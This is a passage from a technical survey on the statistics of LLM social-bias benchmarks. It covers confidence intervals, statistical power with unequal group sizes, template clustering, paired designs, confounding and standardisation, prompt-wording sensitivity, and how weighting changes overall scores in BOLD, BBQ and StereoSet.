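The confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true gap. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if its interval excludes zero.

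*Power* is the probability of getting a significant result when there is a real gap of a given size. For 80% power, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. The significance threshold is 1.96 standard errors, so half of all tests would miss a true gap of exactly that size. Adding 0.84 raises power to 80% because an estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value only 20% of the time. These figures are approximate, since the variance changes a little if the small group's true rate is well above or below 20%.

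The first two rows both have 2,000 prompts in total, but the uneven split more than doubles the standard error. The third row shows that collecting more prompts for the larger group barely helps. Even with unlimited prompts for that group, the 100 prompts in the small group leave a standard error of √(0.16/100), or 4.0 points.

Two groups of equal size give the same precision as two unequal groups when each is as large as the harmonic mean of the unequal sizes, 2/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). For groups of 1,900 and 100, the harmonic mean is 190, so a benchmark with 380 prompts split evenly would estimate the gap as precisely as this one with 2,000. The harmonic mean can never be more than twice the size of the smaller group, however large the other group is.

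In BOLD, at the same 20% rate, the gap between European Americans and African Americans has a standard error of 1.1 points. The gap between European Americans and Hispanic Americans has a standard error of 4.0 points, so the true gap would have to be about 11 points for a test to have 80% power. This problem affects every comparison that involves the 103 Hispanic prompts, but no others.

In the invented benchmark from the first section, two gaps of the same size support different conclusions. Muslims and Christians differ by 10 points, and so do Hindus and Muslims. The first gap has a 95% interval of about 5 to 15 points. The benchmark has only 50 Hindu prompts, so the interval for the second gap runs from −3.5 to 23.5 points, and the model may not treat Hindus worse than Muslims at all.

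For groups this small, the interval becomes unreliable because it assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is a good approximation only with enough data. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known true rates and found that, with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals for a single rate contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model wrote no negative completions for BOLD's 103 Hispanic prompts, the formula would wrongly give a standard error of zero, as though the true rate were certain. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for single rates, would run from 0 to 3.6%. To compare two small groups, they recommend a Bayesian method that draws many plausible rates for each group given its results and measures the spread of the differences.

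### Chance gaps and missed gaps

When one group is small, researchers are more likely to report a gap that arose by chance as bias, or to miss a real gap and report that the model treats the groups alike.

The first mistake is especially common when an auditor uses a fixed threshold, such as calling any gap of 5 points or more a sign of bias. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) object that such rules treat a group of 10 the same as one of 10,000. They propose tests that adjust to group size. Suppose a model treats two groups identically, with a 20% rate for both. With 1,000 prompts for each group, it will show a gap of at least 5 points in either direction about 0.5% of the time. With 1,900 prompts for one group and 100 for the other, it will show a gap that large about 22% of the time.

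A significance test keeps false alarms to about 5% in both designs, but it misses more real gaps in the lopsided one. If the true gap is 5 points, the test detects it about 80% of the time in the balanced design and about 23% of the time in the lopsided one. An observed gap has to reach 8 points to be significant in the lopsided design, so every significant result in the right direction overstates a true gap of 5 points by at least 60%.

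Gaps of this size are realistic. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide which job applicants to interview, and varied details such as the applicant's name or gender. The biases they flagged in this task shifted the interview rate by 2.7 to 5.1 points. These estimates are uncertain, since about a third of the biases flagged across all their tasks have 95% intervals that include zero. At a 20% rate, detecting a 4-point gap with 80% power takes about 1,570 prompts per group. Even with unlimited prompts for the larger group, the smaller one needs at least 785, which is more than the 639 prompts BOLD has for all seven of its religions together.

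"No significant difference" is therefore weak evidence of similar treatment when one group is small. If a test uses 1,900 prompts for one group and 100 for the other and measures a gap of zero, the interval still includes an 8-point gap in how often the model produces negative text. To claim that the model treats the groups similarly, a researcher needs an interval narrow enough to rule out any gap that would matter.

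### Ethayarajh's bound

*Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) makes the best-known argument that bias datasets are too small. It considers a hypothetical program that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is 5 percentage points more accurate when a sentence fits gender stereotypes. To conclude with 95% confidence that the program is biased, researchers would need at least 11,903 examples. That is about 3.8 times the 3,160 examples in WinoBias, then the largest dataset of its kind.

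The method starts by assigning a cost to each answer, here 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. It divides the cost by the share of examples that belong to the same group, and makes the result positive for one group and negative for the other. The average of these contributions estimates the gap. Bernstein's inequality, a theorem about averages of bounded quantities, then limits how likely the estimate is to be off by more than t:

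Pr(|estimate − true gap| > t) ≤ 2 exp( −nt² / (2σ² + 2Ct/(3γ)) )

Here n is the total number of examples, C the largest possible cost, σ² the variance of the contributions and γ a lower bound on the smaller group's share of the population. The method assumes that examples are independent and that researchers know C and γ. It doesn't assume a normal distribution, and the bound holds for samples of any size.

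That generality makes the intervals wide. Ethayarajh tested them on a large set of sentence pairs from ten genres, using genres in place of social groups and disagreement between human annotators as the quantity compared. With samples of only 100 examples, the 95% intervals contained the true difference every time, whereas an exact method would miss it 5% of the time. With 500 examples split equally, the interval for government documents ran from just above zero to about 12 points, while the true difference was 2.9 points.

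The figure of 11,903 also depends on an extreme value for the variance. With two equal groups, an example contributes 0 if the program gets it right and +2 or −2 if it gets it wrong, so the variance is about four times the error rate. Ethayarajh sets the variance to 4, the value for a program that gets every sentence wrong and therefore can't be more accurate on one group than on the other. The table shows how many examples are needed for an observed 5-point gap to be significant under less extreme assumptions.

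| Method | Examples needed in total |
|---|---|
| Bernstein bound, variance of 4 | 11,903 |
| Bernstein bound, 20% of answers wrong | about 2,450 |
| Ordinary interval, 50% of answers wrong (the widest case) | about 1,540 |
| Ordinary interval, 20% of answers wrong | about 980 |

For a program with a 20% error rate, WinoBias would be large enough even by the Bernstein bound. The worst-case variance becomes much more extreme when groups are unequal. If one group has 5% of the examples, Ethayarajh's formula requires about 1.2 million examples in total, while an ordinary interval at a 20% error rate requires about 5,200.

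The table covers only an observed gap of 5 points. A program whose true gap is 5 points would show a smaller one about half the time. Detecting that true gap with 80% power takes about 2,000 examples at a 20% error rate, or 3,100 at 50%. WinoBias has just enough examples for the 50% rate, if they are independent. Ethayarajh's wider complaint does hold for smaller gaps, since detecting a 2-point gap with 80% power at a 20% error rate would take about 12,600 examples by the ordinary calculation, four times as many as WinoBias has.

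### Prompts from the same template

All these calculations treat each prompt as independent evidence, but prompts built from templates are rarely independent. An opening such as "The police were looking for a [group] man who" tends to produce grim completions for any group, while "My [group] neighbour baked" tends to produce pleasant ones. A hundred variants of the police sentence will tend to score badly together, so after the first few, the rest add little information about how the model writes about people in general.

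The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this dependence. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between templates. It is 0 if the template makes no difference, and 1 if every variant of a template gets the same score. With m variants per template, each score is correlated with m − 1 others, and this multiplies the variance of the average by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

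Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision. For 26 templates with 100 variants each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 2,600 prompts are equivalent to 2,600/10.9, or about 240, independent prompts. At a 20% rate, the standard error of the group's average is 2.6 points, while the usual formula gives 0.8.

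| Templates | Variants of each | Prompts | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 100 | 2,600 | 239 |
| 26 | 1,000 | 26,000 | 258 |
| 260 | 10 | 2,600 | 1,368 |
| 2,600 | 1 | 2,600 | 2,600 |

Using ten times as many variants raises the effective sample size by the equivalent of 19 prompts. The effective sample size can't exceed 260, the number of templates divided by ρ, so more precision requires more templates.

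Prompt counts can therefore exaggerate how skewed a benchmark is. BBQ has about eight times as many questions on socioeconomic status as on sexual orientation, but each set comes from 25 templates. If the correlation between questions from the same template were 0.1 and each template in a set produced the same number of questions, the two sets would have effective sample sizes of about 242 and 198. A group with more prompts can also have the smaller effective sample size. Under the same assumptions, 1,000 prompts from ten templates would have an effective sample size of 92, compared with 100 for 100 unrelated sentences.

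The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and measured values vary widely. In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give less technical answers to people who mention a disability. They put 500 questions to five models, with 26 ways of mentioning a disability, which gave 65,000 pairs of answers. Results for the same question had a correlation of 0.45, so the 65,000 pairs carry about as much information as 1,100 independent ones. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation sway a model's judgements, found a correlation of only 0.066 for its test items, but still treats its 8,387 bias scores as equivalent to about 870 independent ones.

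In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the design-effect formula on school mathematics problems built from templates, where the correlation was about 0.74. Repeated draws of 100 problems from 100 templates gave scores with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals stayed about as wide but contained the true score only 51% of the time.

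The simple formula predicted a 2.8-fold increase in the spread, but Qiu measured a 3.5-fold increase on held-out problems. Most of the discrepancy arose because drawing 100 templates used up a large part of a limited supply, which made that design more precise than the formula predicts. Correcting for this made the prediction almost exact.

Researchers don't have to know ρ in advance. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which estimate the dependence from the results themselves. The calculation takes every pair of scores within a cluster, such as a template, and multiplies their distances from the overall average. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, most products are positive and the standard error grows:

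SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts i and j in the same cluster. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. But the method needs a fair number of clusters. In Qiu's experiment, a related technique that resamples whole templates produced intervals that contained the true value 85% of the time with ten templates. Qiu suggests estimating the correlation from earlier results or a pilot study instead.

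Running the same prompt several times raises the same issue, with the prompt as the cluster. Miller considers a case where the chance of a positive score varies evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. Repeated answers can then remove at most two thirds of the variance. Under that assumption, running 50 prompts about Hindus ten times each would give the same precision as running 125 prompts once, and more repeats could not raise that equivalent above 150.

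### Paired comparisons

In a crossed design, where every group goes into every template, researchers can compare the groups within each template and average the differences. A template that invites hostile text about everyone raises both scores, and most of its effect cancels. For n pairs with a rate of about p in both groups and a correlation r between the paired scores, the standard error is

SE(paired) = √( 2p(1 − p)(1 − r)/n )

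With 1,000 pairs at a 20% rate, the standard error of the gap falls from 1.8 points at r = 0 to 1.3 at r = 0.5 and 0.8 at r = 0.8. The smallest gap detectable with 80% power falls from 5.0 points to 3.5 and 2.2. At r = 0.8, pairing gives the same precision as five times as many unpaired prompts.

Most measurements of r come from comparisons of models on the same questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to the variance of a single model's scores, which corresponds to r = 0.5. On a test of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, but only 2 to 4 with pairing and several answers per problem. One model's responses to two prompts that differ by a single word may well be more strongly correlated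 than two models' responses to the same question, but r has to be estimated from the data.

For yes-or-no decisions, only pairs with different outcomes contribute to the gap between groups. If, among n pairs, b favour one group and c favour the other, the gap is (b − c)/n, and *McNemar's test* checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. Arcuschin and colleagues used it on 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The reported significance level implies a standard error of about 0.75 points. Two unrelated sets of 2,500 applications would have given a standard error of about 1.4 points if the approval rate was near 50%.

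Pairing requires equal numbers from each group, so a benchmark with 1,900 prompts for one group and 100 for the other can supply at most 100 pairs. At r = 0.5, 100 matched pairs give a standard error of 4.0 points, slightly smaller than the standard error from all 2,000 prompts unmatched.

CrowS-Pairs uses separate sets of pairs to measure bias against Jews and bias against Muslims, so the pairing doesn't help researchers compare the two. Even if only two religions split the benchmark's 105 religion pairs equally, the gap between two scores near 60% would have a standard error of almost 10 points. The true gap would have to be about 27 points for a test to detect it with 80% power.

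Pairing and clustering are often both needed. Some templates affect groups differently, as an opening about terrorism might for Muslims and Christians, and pairing doesn't cancel those effects. Miller gives a version of the clustered formula that uses paired differences instead of scores. Counting pairs correctly also matters. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) treats each test item as one observation, however many versions of it the model answers.

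### Guidance on error bars

Few benchmarks follow this advice. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that only 16% did any statistical testing. It recommends that creators report the sample size, justify its statistical power and give the uncertainty of every main score. This is not hard, since the free software library *evalci* (2026) computes clustered standard errors and the number of items needed to detect a given gap.

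Miller's rule of thumb is that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. It comes from an example in which 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference between two models with 80% power. The example uses a variance of 1/9 for the paired differences, but Miller's inputs imply 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 727. Both figures count independent questions for a single comparison, so a fairness benchmark needs that many for each pair of groups.

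*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on how to analyse benchmark results. It separates a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, as NIST's announcement, *New Report*, explains. The same distinction applies to gaps between groups. For someone interested only in BOLD's exact prompts, the 103 Hispanic prompts are the whole population, and enough repeated runs would measure the gap as precisely as desired. But almost everyone wants to know how the model treats Hispanic Americans more generally, so the standard error has to reflect the small number of prompts.

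*Best Practice* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. It advises evaluators to check a benchmark's statistical power and favours diverse test items. But it mainly concerns tests of what models can do, and excludes tests of how likely they are to behave in a certain way, such as how often a model writes hostile text about a group.

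Standard errors also leave out uncertainty that more prompts can't reduce. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows in simulations that ordinary confidence intervals omit variation from the wording of instructions and the choice of grading model. As the number of items grows, the intervals shrink around an estimate that may be wrong for these reasons, so they contain the true value less often. In a comparison between groups, a grader that is equally harsh on all text does less damage because much of the error cancels. But a grader that rates text about Muslims as more hostile than the same text about Christians creates a false gap, which a larger or better balanced benchmark would only measure more precisely.

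## Groups tested on different prompts

Unequal group sizes leave the expected gap unchanged only if the groups' prompts are of the same kind, and in many benchmarks they aren't. If one group's prompts are mostly about crime and another's are mostly about the arts, the measured gap combines differences in how the model treats the groups with differences in subject matter, a problem called *confounding*. Collecting more prompts in the same proportions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't separate the two effects.

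### A gap without a biased model

Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts for each of two groups. The model being tested writes something negative for 30% of prompts about crime and 10% of prompts about the arts, whichever group the prompt mentions.

| Group | Crime prompts | Negative | Arts prompts | Negative | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 24 | 20 | 2 | 26% |
| B | 20 | 6 | 80 | 8 | 14% |

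The gap is 12 points, although the group itself has no effect on the model's responses. With 1,000 prompts per group in the same proportions, the 95% interval would run from about 8.5 to 15.5 points, so a researcher would be very confident that the model is biased when it isn't.

Let pₖₜ be the share of group k's prompts that are of type t, and μₖₜ the model's true rate for that group and type. The expected gap then splits exactly into two sums:

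E[ȳⱼ − ȳₖ] = Σₜ ½(pⱼₜ + pₖₜ)(μⱼₜ − μₖₜ) + Σₜ ½(μⱼₜ + μₖₜ)(pⱼₜ − pₖₜ)

The sum on the left measures how differently the model treats the groups on prompts of the same type, and the sum on the right measures the effect of differences in the content of the groups' prompts. In the example, the left sum is zero and the right sum is 30 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.6, or 12 points.

Differences in prompt content can hide a bias as well as create one. If the model wrote negatively about group B for 50% of crime prompts and 20% of arts prompts, B's average would also be 26%. The gap would be zero, even though the model wrote negatively about B more often on both subjects.

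### Standardisation

*Standardisation* removes the content sum by giving every group the same mix of prompt types. Demographers do this with age when they compare death rates in a young country and an old one. For the table above, the steps are:

1. Sort every prompt into a type, before looking at the model's responses.
2. Calculate each group's rate within each type. For A, this is 24/80 = 30% for crime and 2/20 = 10% for the arts. For B, it is 6/20 = 30% and 8/80 = 10%.
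3. Choose one mix of types for all groups, such as half crime and half arts.
4. Average each group's rates using that mix, which gives 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20% for both groups.
5. Subtract one standardised average from the other. The gap is now zero.

With wₜ for the chosen share of type t, the standardised average is

ȳₖ(std) = Σₜ wₜ ȳₖₜ

The correction raises the standard error of the gap from 5.6 to 6.8 points, because it relies heavily on the 20 crime prompts for B and the 20 arts prompts for A.

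The standardised gap also depends on the chosen mix of prompts whenever the gap differs between types. If the model wrote negatively about A for 40% of crime prompts and the other rates stayed the same, the standardised gap would be 8 points with a mix of 80% crime and 2 points with a mix of 20%. If the model wrote negatively more often about A in crime prompts but more often about B in arts prompts, changing the mix could even change which group appeared worse off. Researchers should therefore report the gap within each type as well as the standardised figure.

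Standardisation fails when a group has no prompts of some type. If B had only arts prompts, its crime rate would be 0/0, which no choice of weights could fix. The true rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so B's standardised average could be anything from 5% to 55%. A's average is 20%, so B's could be anywhere from 15 points lower to 35 points higher. Dropping crime from the comparison gives a valid gap for the arts alone. Assuming that the model treats B the same on crime as on the arts gives a complete answer, but B's crime rate then comes entirely from the assumption. The only real remedy is to write crime prompts about B, and two or three won't be enough. With just two, the uncertainty in B's crime rate alone would add about 16 points to the standard error of its average.

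The method can adjust only for recorded prompt types. If A's crime prompts were about suspects and B's were about detectives, classifying both as "crime" would leave most of the difference between the prompts uncorrected.

It can also be reasonable not to adjust for differences in the subjects of the prompts. If people tend to request crime stories about a group, an estimate of how much hostile text about that group readers will see in ordinary use should include the effect of those requests. But this only works if the prompts cover subjects in the same proportions as actual use, which is true of few benchmarks.

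### Wikipedia sentences in BOLD

Dhamala and colleagues took all of BOLD's gender prompts from articles about actors, because men and women with Wikipedia articles tend to have different professions. They describe no such control for race. The race prompts, such as "Over the years, Isaac Hayes was able", depend on who is on each group's list and what those people's articles cover.

They also scored the original Wikipedia sentences, which gives a rough check on the prompts. The table shows how much more often a text expressed a positive attitude towards the person when the prompt was about a man. CTRL is a language model that imitates different kinds of writing, depending on a tag at the start of the prompt.

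| Source of text | Men | Women | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 37.8% | 31.1% | 6.7 |
| BERT | 23.7% | 22.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-2 | 21.8% | 18.6% | 3.2 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 35.9% | 29.3% | 6.6 |
| CTRL, opinion style | 26.5% | 16.2% | 10.3 |
| CTRL, "thoughts" style | 35.1% | 27.6% | 7.5 |

The 6.6-point gap for CTRL in its Wikipedia style may not reflect a bias in the model, because the human-written sentences have almost the same gap, even with profession held constant. The prompts may lead to warmer sentences about men, or the model may have learned a bias from Wikipedia's writers, and these figures can't separate the two. Subtracting Wikipedia's gap from the model's would remove the effect of content, but it would also hide any prejudice the model had copied.

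For race, the Wikipedia sentences express a negative attitude toward African Americans 1.3 points more often than toward European Americans, while the largest gap for any model is 0.9 points. Dhamala and colleagues see a consistent bias against African Americans, partly because the negative share is higher for them in five of six sources, but one of those five is Wikipedia. The standard errors are around one point, so none of the six gaps is distinguishable from zero.

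BOLD uses different sentences for each group. Zhang and colleagues report that sentences about Muslims get lower regard scores than sentences about Christians "despite the controlled structure", and they suspect the scoring software. But BOLD has no controlled structure. Its sentences about Islam and Christianity come from different articles and make different points, so the gap could easily come from differences in the text.

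Researchers could standardise much of BOLD by labelling each race prompt with the person's profession and the subject of the sentence. They couldn't do this for Hinduism because it has only 12 prompts, and sorting those into four subjects would leave about three in each.

### Stereotypes in BBQ

BBQ avoids confounding within each question but not between groups. Parrish and colleagues reverse each question, vary the order in which the two parties appear, and balance the texts that supply an answer so that half confirm the stereotype and half contradict it. These controls make BBQ a sound test of whether a model applies a particular stereotype to a particular group.

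Comparing the two groups' scores isn't a sound test of whether the model is more biased against Muslims than against Jews, because the templates link the two groups with different stereotypes. If prompts are grouped by stereotype, the two groups have no prompt types in common, so standardisation is impossible.

A group's bias score depends on which stereotypes are tested, because models don't apply them all equally. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model that Parrish and colleagues tested, showed very little bias when the question linked Black people with anger or violence, and more when it linked them with crime. If a model had a bias score of 0.4 on crime templates and zero on anger templates, a group with three crime templates and one anger template would average 0.3, while a group with one crime template and three anger templates would average 0.1.

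Scores for whole axes have the same weakness. Physical appearance had one of the highest bias scores in BBQ, mainly because of templates about obesity. In one of them, UnifiedQA named the obese student as the owner of a sloppy room 80.1% of the time and never named the other student. With fewer templates about weight and more about, say, height, the axis could have had a very different score.

### What crossing controls

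Inserting every group into every template makes pⱼₜ equal to pₖₜ for every type, so the content sum is zero. The treatment sum remains and still depends on the templates. Suppose a researcher inserted every religion into every BBQ religion template. Jews and Muslims would then be tested on identical content, but a set with many templates about greed and few about terrorism would probably make the model look more biased against Jews than against Muslims.

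Crossing every template with every group also dilutes stereotypes that fit only one group. For example, the accusation of divided loyalties has long been aimed at Jews but makes little sense when applied to atheists. If a model gives a hostile answer 60% of the time on the one template in ten that fits a group, and 10% of the time on the rest, the group's average is 15%. That is only 5 points above the average for a group that none of the templates fit, although the gap on the relevant template is 50 points. It makes more sense to use crossed templates for comparisons between groups and to report each group-specific stereotype separately.

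Groups can also receive different text even when a design nominally pairs every scenario with every group. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), a language model wrote 70 scenarios, such as a loan application or a request for parole, and then filled in each one for 135 combinations of age, race and gender, producing 9,450 prompts. Human raters gave a sample of 405 prompts an average quality score of 4.76 out of 5. Anthropic's Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and was less favourable to older people.

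In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor later compared the prompts with each other. They formed 1,890 sets of five prompts that should have differed only in race, but 1,729 of the sets (91%) still differed after they removed the race terms. Some of the differences were trivial, but others weren't. For example, in a scenario about joining the army, the prompts called a 60-year-old Black woman "young" and a 60-year-old white woman "elderly". Raters who see one prompt at a time can't notice such differences.

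Christian and Mazor didn't rerun the original test on Claude 2.0, so nobody knows how much these differences affected its results. In their own experiments, software fills in the group terms. They left age out because pairing every age with every prompt had produced a 20-year-old retired teacher and a 100-year-old army recruit. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still favoured Black people with the cleaner prompts, which suggests that bad templates don't explain the whole pattern.

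### Early rewording experiments

In 2022, two research teams tested how much measured bias changes when the templates change but the demographic groups stay the same. The models were small and are now obsolete, but the experiments explain much of the later distrust of templates.

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded templates from earlier studies and tested them on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model from Facebook. The results changed most for the template "[person] is [trait]". With the original wording, the model associated 21% of negative traits more strongly with men than with women. That figure rose to 71% when they changed "is" to "was" and fell to 3% when they changed it to "can be described as".

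They also wrote 40 variants of seven templates for testing whether software rates sentences about men as more positive than sentences about women. Thirteen led to a different verdict from the original. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nine of the 13 went from a significant gap in favour of men to no significant gap, which can happen after a tiny change in the numbers. Only one reversed the direction of the gap.

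Winogender's sentences test whether a program links a pronoun with a different person when "he" becomes "she". In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) edited these sentences by replacing words with synonyms, or by adding an adjective or a clause such as "who just returned from the beach". The table gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which the program's answer changed with the pronoun, for three of the five programs they tested.

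| Version of Winogender | SpanBERT | UnifiedQA, small | UnifiedQA, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8 | 5.8 | 15.4 |
| Synonyms | 7.9 | 7.5 | 15.8 |
| Clause after the occupation | 4.5 | 5.5 | 23.5 |
| Clause after the other person | 10.3 | 8.0 | 15.8 |
| Adjective after the occupation | 4.9 | 5.4 | 25.5 |

Winogender has only 240 such pairs, so the synonyms changed SpanBERT's result by a net five pairs, which is unremarkable. The increases of 8 and 10 points for the large UnifiedQA model are harder to dismiss. However, the adjectives are a questionable test because some of them, including "beautiful", "gentle" and "aggressive", carry gender stereotypes of their own, which the clauses don't.

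Selvam and colleagues also tested how the choice of items affects scores, without changing the wording. They used a dataset of about two million sentence pairs covering 164 occupations, such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The man bought a bagel". The right answer is always that neither sentence settles whether the other is true. In each of 100 trials, they rebuilt the dataset from a random 10% of the occupations. The scores of three models overlapped so much that their ranking often depended on which occupations were sampled. Scores varied less when the sample included more occupations.

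Making the verbs negative ("did not buy") reversed another ranking on the same dataset. One model's share of correct answers fell from 41.6% to 13.4%, while RoBERTa's rose from 15.3% to 20.0%. The paper describes the fall as a reduction in bias, but by its definition a lower share means more bias.

Variation in the gap from template to template could help explain these results. If the standard deviation across templates were 8 points, this variation would produce a standard error of 8 points in a benchmark with one template and about 1 point in one with 70 independent templates. Seshadri and colleagues found their largest swings in tasks that had a single original template. Tamkin and colleagues used 70 scenarios, and their results were stable when they rewrote the scenarios in the first person, as bulleted lists or in emotional language.

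### Tests on newer models

Newer models remain sensitive to wording. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, found that the ranking of models by social bias changed with the prompt. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models which pronoun fits a person with a given physical attribute, such as long hair. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an instruction. On average, these changes moved about half of the probability from one pronoun to another, usually away from "he" and towards "they". Some of this movement is to be expected, because asking for "the gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind" is a different question from asking for "the word". More worryingly, they also found that small edits to prompts from earlier studies often shifted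 or reversed the bias.

Words that identify a group can also carry other information. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models, including GPT-5.2, the same questions about health, pay and the law. They signalled the user's race with a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, using 14.8 million prompts. For each question, they measured how much the cue changed the model's answer compared with no cue. The type of cue mattered more than the race it signalled. The changes had a correlation of about 0.98 between Black and white users with the same type of cue, but only 0.66 between different types of cue for the same race. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues indicated a bias in favour of Black users and others a bias against them.

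If a benchmark identifies one group by names and another by labels, a difference in results could come from either the group or the cue, even when the templates are identical. BBQ has a mild version of this problem, because only its race and gender axes include templates with proper names. Parrish and colleagues rightly analyse those templates separately.

The choice of prompt set can also change which group scores worse. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on BOLD's prompts and on a set of short templates such as "The woman is the most". According to one toxicity classifier, text about women was roughly 15% less toxic than text about men with BOLD's prompts and 30% more toxic with the templates. The answer format can have similar effects. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in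 Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three small models 360 BBQ questions about gender as multiple choice, as statements to rate for agreement and as open questions. Across these questions and a set of opinion-survey items, changing the format sometimes reversed the ranking of the models.

Some findings of bias do persist when the prompt changes. *SPAGBias* (2026) tests whether models associate particular places with men or women. Changing the order of the answer options had a large effect on the output, but every model still showed significant bias. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and another closed model rate 500 locations on qualities such as intelligence and morality. Neither model showed less bias with the original template than with reworded ones, so there was no sign that developers had trained them to pass that wording.

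Reversing the rating scale did change how often GPT-6 Luna refused to answer. When the prompt gave only a place's coordinates, refusals on intelligence rose from 10% to 61%. Refusals can unbalance a crossed design. Suppose the model from the start of this section receives 50 crime prompts and 50 arts prompts about each group. If it refuses 40 of the crime prompts about A and none about B, its answers about A are mostly about the arts. A's expected average is then 13.3% and B's is 20%, a gap of nearly 7 points even though the prompts were matched. The unequal refusals are themselves a difference in treatment, and researchers should report them separately. To compare the remaining answers, they have to count each group's remaining prompts of each type and standardise over those.

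## Overall scores and reweighting

Published results often reduce a benchmark to one overall score. Skewed coverage affects this score much more directly than it affects a gap between two groups, because each group or axis counts in proportion to its share of the prompts unless someone chooses other weights.

### A ranking that depends on the weights

Suppose a researcher tests two models on StereoSet, using the shares that Zhang and colleagues report. The models and their scores are invented. A model's bias score here is the percentage of the time it prefers the stereotype, minus the neutral 50%, so a model that prefers the stereotype 70% of the time scores 20.

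| Axis | Share of prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 46.3% | 4 | 8 |
| Profession | 38.0% | 5 | 8 |
| Gender | 11.9% | 10 | 6 |
| Religion | 3.8% | 20 | 4 |
| Average, weighted by prompts | | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| Average, all axes equal | | 9.75 | 6.5 |

Model A's prompt-weighted average is 0.463 × 4 + 0.380 × 5 + 0.119 × 10 + 0.038 × 20, or 5.7. Model A looks less biased than model B when every prompt counts equally, but more biased when every axis counts equally.

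A larger benchmark wouldn't settle which model is better, because the two averages measure different things and a researcher has to decide which one matters. StereoSet has 16,995 items, and if they were independent, the difference between the two models would have a standard error of about 0.5 points with prompt weights and 0.9 with equal weights. Model A's lead of 1.9 points with prompt weights and model B's lead of 3.25 points with equal weights would both be highly significant.

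If the other three axes keep their relative shares, model B moves ahead once religion has more than about 14% of the weight, well below the 25% it would have under equal weighting. If one model had the lower score on all four axes, it would have the lower average under any weights, so this is worth checking before arguing about which weights to use.

Prompt weights also affect which improvements show up in the overall score. Cutting a model's race score by 10 points lowers its overall score by 4.6 points, while the same cut for religion lowers it by 0.4. Zhang and colleagues correctly warn that a model can therefore look fairer overall after improving only on the axes with the most prompts. This risk is the best argument for reweighting StereoSet's overall score.

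### Weights inside the scoring rule

Some scoring rules don't weight each category by its share of the prompts. StereoSet's official score, for example, averages over target terms instead of items. Nadeem and colleagues list about 102 items per term for religion but about 54 per term for race, so each religion item counts about half as much as a race item.

By those counts, religion also makes up about 7% of the items, not the 3.8% in Zhang and colleagues' survey. The counts for the four axes add up to 17,711, more than the stated total, so they aren't fully reliable either. The survey's figure is close to religion's share of the terms, 3.7%, so the example above closely approximates the official score. With Nadeem and colleagues' item counts as weights, model A would still be ahead, by 6.2 to 7.5.

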